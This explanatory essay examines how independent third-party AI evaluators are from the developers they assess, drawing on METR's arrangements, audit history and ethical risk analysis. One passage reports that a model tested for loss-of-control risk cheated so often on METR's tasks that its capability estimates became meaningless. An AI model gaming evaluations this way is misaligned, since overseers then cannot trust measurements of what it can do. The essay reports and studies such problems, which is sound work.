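# Independence of third-party evaluators from the developers whose AI systems they assess

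## What third-party evaluation is and what independence means

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people outside the organisation that built an AI system assess the system or the way its developer manages risk. Developers test their own systems and know them best, but they gain from a favourable result. Outside evaluators check developers' claims and look for harms the developers overlooked. They examine software that screens job applicants, systems that decide what people see on online platforms, and the models of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. How far anyone can rely on their findings depends partly on their independence, which is their freedom to reach and publish a conclusion the developer would dislike.

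An evaluation from June 2026 shows how many separate arrangements can affect an evaluator's independence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. As for who chose METR, its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation as a "partnership" with OpenAI, which describes its outside testing in general as "inviting external experts". METR takes no compensation for such work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

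OpenAI decided what METR could see. It let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version, gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought (the text of its intermediate reasoning), and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said it had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions at their request. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

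The limits on access also affected the result. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number, but still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's assessment therefore rested partly on the developer's own figures, as METR openly reported.

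### First, second and third parties

Auditors conventionally classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this classification to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a party that has a contract with the company, or someone that party hires, as when a public agency buys a face recognition system and has it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the product, usually against existing standards.

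Most of the confusion comes from contractors hired by the developer. Some people call them third parties because their staff work elsewhere. Others, as Raji and colleagues noted, would deny that their work is external at all, because the developer pays for it. They gave the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the audit's scope, communicated the results to the public through its own public relations channels, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. ORCAA may have done careful work, but it was HireVue's supplier, so "second party" is the better description.

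How independent a third-party evaluation is therefore depends on its terms. A third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one, in Raji and colleagues' words, if the company under examination selects and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and if the findings have few mandatory consequences. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol falls somewhere between that and full independence, because METR took no fee and ran its own tests, but OpenAI set the access and could veto part of the text. Raji and colleagues also use a stricter term, external oversight, for work by people with no employment or contractual tie to the target. Read literally, that definition would exclude METR's evaluation, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract.

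An audit is also narrower than an evaluation, which can be any structured assessment. An audit measures a system or a developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. METR wrote in an early post about its role that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is similarly cautious, judging in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

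### Independence in fact and in appearance

The idea that an examiner must both be independent and look independent comes from financial auditing. A company pays the accountants who check its books, but investors and lenders rely on the result and cannot see whether the accountants judged impartially. Accountants' professional codes therefore came to distinguish independence in fact, which is freedom from influence on one's judgement, from independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would make a reasonable observer doubt it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on auditors requires both, so an accountant fails it if they are incapable of impartial judgement or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think they were. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that appearance matters because accurate accounts are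 of limited use if the public does not also see the auditor as an independent professional.

US rules for auditors grew stricter after the collapse of the energy company Enron. As Raji and colleagues recount, Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many observers believe that those fees and the fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Independence rules prohibit auditors from having close relationships with clients or helping to prepare the statements they will check. Regulators can fine offenders or bar them from the industry without proving that a forbidden tie changed any particular judgement, which would often be impossible.

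Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applied this accountants' standard to METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would ordinarily be considered conflicted, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under such a rule. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account but does not remove them. The objection is about appearance, so it would hold even if every METR finding were sound, and showing that a finding was slanted would require other evidence.

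An evaluator can also lack independence for reasons that no register of shareholdings or past jobs would reveal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who worries about not being invited back after anything short of a glowing report. He argues that AEF-1, a standard of minimum independence, access and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organisations), cannot remove that pressure.

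### Three sides of independence, and its degrees

A developer can influence an evaluator through the evaluator's institution, finances or methods. Institutional independence concerns who owns and governs the evaluator and who has editorial control, the power to decide what a report concludes and whether it is published. Financial independence concerns fees, shares, other business with the developer, and benefits in kind such as free tokens. Methodological independence concerns who chooses the questions, the tests and the evidence.

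Current statements of principle are firmest about ownership and money. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer. The signatories ask for full editorial control and disclosure of conflicts of interest. They would rule out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, evaluators that do other significant business with those companies, and any payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic, itself a developer, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

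Independence of method is harder to define. UK AISI counts choosing which risks to test for as part of independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, also says outside assessment adds "methodological independence", but in its account developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. An evaluator who is brought in late and for a short time may choose every test and still have no say over most of what matters. Raji and colleagues criticise a more obvious case of developer influence, a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped to frame the auditors' questions.

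An evaluator can be more independent in some respects than in others, and its position can change from one job to the next. For its tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) reported the same editing arrangement when it published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came between the two, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For that study, METR had far more inside information and different rules for publication.

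| What METR assessed | What METR could use | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 (METR) | Released models, with no company involvement | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (METR) | Model access, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | Approve it, and legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 (METR) | Ten business days of model access for capability tests | Review and edit it, with METR signing off the result |
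| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 (METR) | Extensive internal information | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

These arrangements cannot be ranked on a single scale of independence. In the November assessment, METR learned the most and freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. With the DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR needed nobody's approval for its text, but it knew nothing about what went on inside those companies.

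### Independence from whom

An evaluator's independence depends on whom it is assessing. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute, and, in small part, a contract with the European AI Office. This gives it some independence from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have less in a review of how well the AI Security Institute or the European AI Office does its job, because both fund it.

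Critics worry about evaluators' ties to different groups. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Bak-Coleman objects that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry. The first complaint presumably implies that evaluators will exaggerate danger, and the second that they will play it down. Both could be true of different people in one organisation, and a rule that satisfied one set of critics might not satisfy the other.

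Each kind of evaluator has its own dependencies. Specialist research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do much of the testing of frontier models. Their policies on fees differ; Apollo Research, for example, generally asks for market rates but refuses pay that depends on the outcome. Companies such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, do similar work. Goodfire signed an agreement with OpenAI in November alongside Apollo Research and METR, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Accounting firms and consultancies such as Accenture, which Anthropic names as one of its evaluators, have experience of corporate review and depend on keeping clients. Government institutes answer to ministers. Academics, journalists and civil society groups often have no relationship with the developer.

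### Invited evaluators and uninvited outsiders

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports up to September 2026, of which twelve were partnerships. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after their release. The same organisation can therefore evaluate some models by invitation and others without it.

When a developer invites an outside evaluator, the evaluator gains access, but the evaluation also becomes part of the developer's case for its product. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the day it released the model, Anthropic said that METR and another outside group had tested the model beforehand. In the accompanying *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that findings from external testing were consistent with its own judgement that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR had cautioned that its work was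 not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but a hurried reader could easily take Anthropic's for an endorsement.

The case for auditors whom companies have not invited is older, and *Outsider Oversight* remains its fullest historical statement. In 2022, legislators in the United States and Europe were including audits in their AI proposals. Raji and colleagues objected that most of these proposals assumed companies would commission, pay for and control the audits. Such audits tend to serve customers and regulators. A company that makes policing software, for example, will put the concerns of the police who use it before those of the neighbourhoods where they use it. Employees who find problems may also suffer for it. Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large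 language models.

Outsiders have found problems that official testers missed. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after Gender Shades, an outside audit from the campaigning group the Algorithmic Justice League. Some systems then turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues credit such outside investigations with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of products. Because these examples are all successes, they don't show how often outsiders found nothing or were wrong.

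Evaluators who work without a developer's invitation can still consult the developer before publishing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness, using only public information. The researchers let each company contest its scores before publication. All ten replied and eight disputed something, but the highest published score was still only 54 out of 100. A right of reply like this can correct mistakes without giving the company a veto. However, researchers who use only public information can record that a company says nothing about its safeguards, but they cannot find out whether the safeguards work.

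Outsiders who try to get past that limit have run into legal trouble. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society critics. At a workshop two years later, Raji still named the lack of protection against retaliation as a barrier, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed safe harbours, which are legal protections for researchers who test systems in good faith.

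In some other industries, auditors have access to confidential information and are also independent of the company they audit. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, from organic food labels to clinical trials, and found that auditors in all of them had some way to get confidential information. In six of the ten third-party schemes, the company paid the auditor and chose it from a pool accredited by an official body. In the other four, a regulator chose and paid the auditor. American nursing homes do not choose their inspectors, but the inspectors still visit the premises, read clinical records and interview people there.

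## Ethical risk when harm depends on the social setting

Much of the harm from AI depends on its social setting. Software works as part of a socio-technical system, which also includes the people who use it, the people it affects, and the institutions and rules around them. Nursing-home inspectors visit the premises because residents' safety depends on staff and routines as well as equipment. Similarly, an AI evaluator who tests only the software may assess it correctly but miss harm that depends on the rest of the system.

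A hypothetical vendor sells a model that scores job applicants' CVs. A hospital buys it to help fill nursing posts. The hospital gets few applicants, most with similar training, and a recruiter reads every CV, whatever its score. A supermarket chain buys the same model to fill thousands of shop jobs. Many of its applicants have career gaps, foreign school certificates or no work history. The software rejects everyone below a set score, and store managers see only the rest.

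### Ethical risk as a failure of responsibility

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) define ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility to another. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system or be affected by other people's use of it. Many responsibilities come with a role, such as a surgeon's duties to patients. Some require people to reduce a risk in advance, and others require them to explain or make amends afterwards. Douglas and colleagues assume that AI systems have no moral responsibility of their own, so the failure is always a human one.

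Ethical risk differs from the risks that companies usually track. Legal risk is a company's exposure to lawsuits and penalties, and a company can wrong people without breaking any law. Reputational risk disappears if nobody finds out about a wrong, but the wrong remains. Safety risk usually means the probability and severity of harm, which is how the European Union's AI Act defines risk. Douglas and colleagues object that definitions based on harm leave out wrongs that happen to injure nobody, such as reckless driving on an empty road. The supermarket could commit this kind of wrong if its software rejected an application unread. The applicant might have had no chance of the job anyway, but the chain may still have owed that person a fair reading.

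Douglas and colleagues apply their definition to a company that runs driverless taxis in a suburb. Passengers depend on the company for their safety, but they chose to ride and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers also depend on it, yet they never agreed to share the road with its cars and can stop it only by campaigning for a ban. Douglas and colleagues call this domination because, apart from the limits set by traffic law, the company can impose risks on these people as it likes. A low crash rate would benefit everyone on the road but wouldn't change that relationship. If a taxi hit a pedestrian, the company would have to explain why, but it would deserve blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and had not taken effective precautions.

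Ordinary drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without asking them, yet few people think all driving is wrong. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments in biology, quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on when imposing such risks is acceptable. He holds that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that others may override this right if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits each person exposed. Whether robotaxis wrong pedestrians therefore depends partly on what pedestrians gain and how well regulators restrain the company, neither of which an engineer could establish by examining the car.

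The definition also assumes some agreement about who owes what to whom. Surgeons have long-established professional codes, but the duties of a company that sells CV-scoring software are much less settled. Two competent evaluators could therefore apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the vendor had failed anyone.

### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

Hansson and his colleague Hélène Hermansson developed a model that helps to find these responsibilities. An analyst using it identifies three parties to a risk: the people who decide on it, the people who benefit and the people exposed. One person can belong to more than one party. The analyst then works through seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list and explain:

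1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people exposed decide on the risk themselves?
5. Do they have all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there some whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

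Hansson later built the model into a longer procedure. In the version in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018), the analyst first assigns the roles, then looks for troubling combinations of them, and only then weighs risks and benefits. In one troubling combination, a party makes the decision and benefits from it but has little exposure to the risk. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to blockchain systems, warns that this arrangement encourages risk-taking and dilutes accountability.

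A developer can have different relationships with different people. Douglas and colleagues describe an AI system that designs surgical robot attachments for individual patients. The developer decides how the system works. Patients and surgeons bear the risk of a bad design but also benefit from a good one. The technician who 3D prints the part bears the same risk but, in their analysis, does not benefit. A developer can also take on risk by contract, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose AI-generated work infringed copyright.

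In the CV example, the vendor decides how the model scores people and earns a fee. The supermarket sets the cut-off score and saves its managers' time. Applicants are harmed by mistakes and may never learn that software rejected them. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant barely affects the supermarket, because thousands of others applied and nobody sees the error. The hospital also decides and benefits, but unlike the supermarket it shares much of the risk, because nurses are scarce and a wrong rejection may leave a post empty. This gives the hospital its own reason to reread low-scoring CVs.

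The people who bear the risk often have the least say. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how vulnerable seven groups were to a range of AI risks. The experts judged users and affected members of the public, including employees subject to AI decisions, to be the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data to be the least.

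The three-party model also helps to explain why independence matters. A developer that decides on a risk, profits from it and does not bear it has little reason to look hard for the harm. If the developer also chooses the evaluator, nobody in the process has the job of looking for harm on behalf of the people exposed to the risk.

### Three layers of evaluation

Evaluators can look for the same risk in several places. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the system itself, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

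Their main example is misinformation. Testing a model can show how often it produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who reads them and how an application presents them, so finding out requires studies with people. Any effect on public trust also depends on fact-checkers, news organisations and the norms of public debate.

A capability test of the CV model might compare its scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. To study human interaction, an evaluator would observe recruiters at work, since some will defer to the scores and others will ignore them. At the systemic layer, the evaluator would ask how many employers use the same model. Individual recruiters make different mistakes, but an applicant whom a widely used model underrates could be rejected by every employer that uses it.

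Weidinger and colleagues also collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three-quarters tested only text. The 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, covered a small part of the problem. Several considered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

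They also suggest that developers have the main responsibility for capability tests, that companies building applications are best placed to study human interaction, and that governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact. All thirteen worked at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, so their employer had an interest in how these duties were divided. They did, however, see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too.

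The CV vendor can give an evaluator its model, but only the supermarket can give access to its hiring process. The supermarket also stands to lose from a bad report. An evaluator of the supermarket's hiring therefore needs to be independent of both organisations, because independence from the vendor would be little help if the supermarket could veto the findings.

### What goes wrong when a model moves

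Programmers manage complexity through abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads people who try to build fair software. They say fairness is a property of a whole system, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of a single tool within it. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps.

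The framing trap is a failure to model everything that determines whether an outcome is fair. One example is software that advises American judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its designers might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if courts use certain thresholds. But judges don't always follow the advice, and if they depart from it more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may be worthless.

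The same thing can happen with CVs, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to each employer, and the model passes 50 from the first group and 45 from the second. The second group's pass rate is 90% of the first's, which is above the 80% ratio that US regulators use as an initial check for discrimination. At the hospital, recruiters reread the rejected CVs and restore ten people from each group, which brings the totals to 60 and 55, a ratio of about 92%. At the supermarket, nobody rereads the rejected CVs. Managers there also discard five of the first group's remaining CVs and 14 of the second's, mostly because of career gaps, which leaves 45 and 31, a ratio of about 69%. The vendor's 90% figure was accurate for the model's output but did not match the final ratio at either employer.

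These numbers assume that the model passes the same share of each group at both employers, which is unlikely. If it learned from the CVs of people with continuous careers, it may do well with the hospital's nurses and badly with the supermarket's applicants. Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers prize reusable code, so they may apply one method to reoffending, loan defaults and hiring as if these were the same problem. Even two courts in the same country can differ too much for a tool to transfer well. Some techniques adjust a model to the statistics of a new population, but they cannot account for the different ideas of fairness that people there may have.

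Moving a model to a new setting can also change how much harm its errors cause. When software wrongly rejects a CV, the applicant may lose the job, but wrongly passing one only makes some extra work for the employer. Selbst and colleagues suggest that in criminal justice the more worrying error may be wrongly classing someone as dangerous, because that person stays locked up. The same error rate is more serious at the supermarket, where a wrong rejection is final, than at the hospital, where a recruiter can correct it.

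The formalism trap is to mistake a mathematical measure for the whole of a social idea. In US law the 80% ratio is only the start of an inquiry, and a court may then ask whether the employer's test is related to the job and whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. For example, an unbroken work history might matter for some nursing posts but hardly at all for stacking shelves. The two remaining traps are ripple effects and solutionism. The ripple effects trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Managers who once read CVs carefully, for instance, may stop once they have scores. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best solution must be technical, when a hospital with forty applicants may not need the software at all.

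Selbst and colleagues use examples and earlier social research on technology to show how a guarantee of fairness can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens.

In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) accept that the design of any large system leaves things out. They trace the omissions that cause problems through the algorithm, the daily work around it, the organisation, and the surrounding laws and institutions. Their case study is a tender for software to recommend jobs to users of a public employment service. If such software learns from biased hiring records, some jobseekers will see fewer suitable vacancies. They may then ask caseworkers for explanations that the caseworkers cannot give, or find that they have no legal basis for a complaint. Some of these problems begin in the buyer's specification, so an evaluator should read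 that document too.

Evaluators can also apply tests in settings they don't fit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test's technical rigour from its fit with the place where people will use the system. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three international exercises by government AI safety institutes. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the framework, including what counted as harm and how to score it. In a 2025 exercise, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Evaluators in that position may have no ties to the developer and still be unable to test for the harms they consider most important.

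### What an evaluator needs to know about each employer

Testing the CV model alone would answer none of the questions in this table, which fills in plausible answers for the two employers.

| What the evaluator needs to know | Hospital | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies, and whether the training data included similar people | Trained nurses with similar CVs | Many first-time workers, migrants and people with career gaps |
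| Who sets the cut-off score, and how often it changes | No fixed cut-off | Head office, which raises it when applications surge |
| What happens to a low-scoring CV | A recruiter reads it | The software rejects it unread |
| How staff treat the scores | Recruiters can overrule them but may defer to them when busy | Managers trust them and then apply their own preferences |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong rejection | The applicant and the hospital | Almost entirely the applicant |
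| What rejected applicants know and can do | They can ask the recruiter for a reason | They don't know that software was involved |
| How many other local employers use the model | None | Several competing chains |

The evaluator would need hiring records, interviews with staff and accounts from applicants, so it would depend on the employer for much of its access. The findings also go out of date. If head office raised the cut-off in December, a favourable report from October might no longer apply, even though the model was the same.

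### Is the concept too broad to measure?

A sceptic could still doubt that ethical risk is a useful concept for an auditor. People have countless responsibilities to one another and disagree about many of them. An audit needs stated criteria, and two honest auditors could choose entirely different ones. The vagueness might also let a developer measure whatever was convenient and announce that it had assessed its ethical risks.

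Researchers often measure broad ideas through narrower things they can observe. Weidinger and colleagues recommend doing this separately at each layer. For the supermarket, an evaluator could count how many rejected CVs a person had read, compare the groups' pass rates after the managers' decisions, and ask experienced recruiters to reread a sample of rejections. Poor measures can mislead evaluators. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotypes that counted innocent associations, such as "Norwegian" with "salmon". They advise evaluators to compare several measures of the same harm and to state what each leaves out. They also acknowledge that some measurements would be intrusive. For example, to compare pass rates by ethnicity, the supermarket would have to record its applicants' ethnicity, and some applicants may not want that.

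Another reply is to assess specific scenarios. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. An analyst considers the source of danger, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what protections already exist. The hospital's second reading of CVs would count as a protection, but the supermarket has no such check. The analyst still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

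Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand present the seven questions as an addition to estimates of probability, useful where a technology is too new for reliable estimates. An evaluator can establish some findings without calculating anything, such as that rejected applicants have no way to appeal. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harm with the people concerned, separates people who build or run a system from people who are affected by it but have no part in it. An evaluator who lists the second group first is less likely to overlook them.

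These replies refute the claim that nobody can assess ethical risk, but they don't produce a single score that would let a buyer rank two vendors. Evaluators still have to make many choices about what to measure. Those choices involve value judgements, and a developer that can influence them can influence the result without altering the data.

### Catastrophic risks and harms people already suffer

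Critics say that current third-party schemes favour catastrophes that may never happen over harms that people already suffer. METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, has dealt largely with loss of control and with how far AI can speed up AI research, and has not tested for harms such as the unfair rejection of job applicants. By contrast, many of the uninvited investigators whom Raji and colleagues described were studying harms that were already occurring.

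The survey by Weidinger and colleagues only partly supports this charge. In 2023, few evaluations covered social and economic harms or the area that includes dangerous information, such as instructions for making biological weapons. Representation harms received far more attention than either, so researchers were not ignoring present harms in general. The stronger complaint is that developers have given some evaluators of catastrophic risk early access and inside information, while people investigating present harms have often had to rely on what they could see from outside.

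There is a serious case for giving catastrophic risks priority over harms such as unfair hiring. A supermarket that discovers it has unfairly rejected applicants can reopen their applications and compensate them, but nobody could reverse an engineered pandemic or compensate everyone it harmed. Few evaluators have the skills to test for such dangers, and the best time to test is before release, when only the developer can grant access. Unfair hiring is hard to study before release, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't yet know which employers will use it or how. Employment law also already covers discrimination, whereas law on the loss of control of AI is much less developed. The three-party model supports the priority too, because a few companies would have made the decisions that led to a catastrophe, while almost everyone would be exposed to it, including future generations,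 whom nobody can consult.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Compensation and legal remedies depend on someone noticing the harm, and the supermarket's applicants don't know that software rejected them. A small unfairness to each of many thousands of people can continue for years without an obvious victim. Catastrophic risk also depends on the social setting. Weidinger and colleagues note that testing whether a model can produce dangerous biological information doesn't show how easily people could use that information or how any resulting hazard would spread.

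They argue that their three layers suit both kinds of risk and could bring together two research communities that have mostly worked apart. That is plausible for methods, but it doesn't settle who should get scarce staff and access. It seems reasonable for the few specialists who test new frontier models before release to put catastrophic risks first. But it would be a mistake to let their priorities define third-party evaluation as a whole, or to treat their results as general approval. Even if the vendor had built its CV model on a frontier model that METR had tested, someone would still need to examine how the supermarket used it.

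## What makes an expert assessment objective

An applicant whom the supermarket's software rejected has no practical way to find out whether the model's scores are fair. She would need the scores of thousands of other applicants, the chain's hiring records and some training in statistics. Most customers, journalists and legislators are in a similar position with other AI systems. The usual argument for outside evaluators starts from there:

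1. Most people who must decide whether to rely on an AI system cannot check the evidence about it.
2. They therefore have to rely on someone who can.
3. The developer can, but it gains from a favourable answer, and outsiders cannot tell how far that has affected its report.
4. They therefore have more reason to trust an equally competent assessor who gains nothing from the answer.

Goldfarb, Hall and three colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, and that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design good tests. All five belong to Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement, so they too have an interest in the conclusion.

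The argument depends heavily on the assessors being "equally competent". A developer's staff usually know their system better than outsiders do, and an outsider who understands it badly may be less reliable than an insider with something to gain. The public therefore needs a way to recognise competence, which is difficult for people who cannot check the evidence.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

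Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A layperson may be unable to tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats answering objections as a modest sign of expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can imitate it. Readers of an AI evaluation get this evidence only if the evaluator is allowed to publish its reasoning and reply to critics.

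Agreement among experts can be stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, depending on how they came to agree. Suppose an evaluator clears 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that a system is safe by four. A second evaluator with the same record, who examines the system separately, multiplies them by four again, but one who repeats the first evaluator's opinion adds nothing. Goldman argued that someone who copies only some of the time also adds nothing, provided they are as likely to copy a mistake as a correct answer. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A second evaluator might, for instance, be good at judging whom to copy. But evaluators who use the same tests may well make the same errors, so counting favourable reports is still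 risky.

Credentials record what other experts thought of someone, so they are only as reliable as the field that awards them. AI evaluation has no widely recognised equivalent of an accountant's licence.

An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. Experiments on paid auditors are better evidence of cause and effect. Goldman also worries about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding. An organisation that raises money to study the dangers of AI has a reason to find some, even if no developer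 pays it.

Alvin Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today can check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An AI evaluator could build a similar record by predicting, for example, which safeguards users will get around after a model's release.

This works best for common harms that appear quickly. If a regulator blocks a system, nobody learns whether it would have been harmful, and an evaluator of catastrophic risks may never see one of its predictions come true. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on psychological research which found that experts develop reliable intuitions in regular environments where they get feedback on their judgements, and that expertise tends to fail in long-range political forecasting. Judging how recruiters use CV scores seems closer to the first kind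 of task, and predicting a loss of control over AI closer to the second. Where evaluators have no track record, outsiders have to rely more on what they can check, including the evaluators' interests.

Removing an evaluator's conflicts of interest does not remove their cognitive biases, so their assessment can still be wrong. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are vulnerable to nearly all the same cognitive biases as novices.

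### Inductive risk

Even an unbiased evaluator has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision is partly ethical. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

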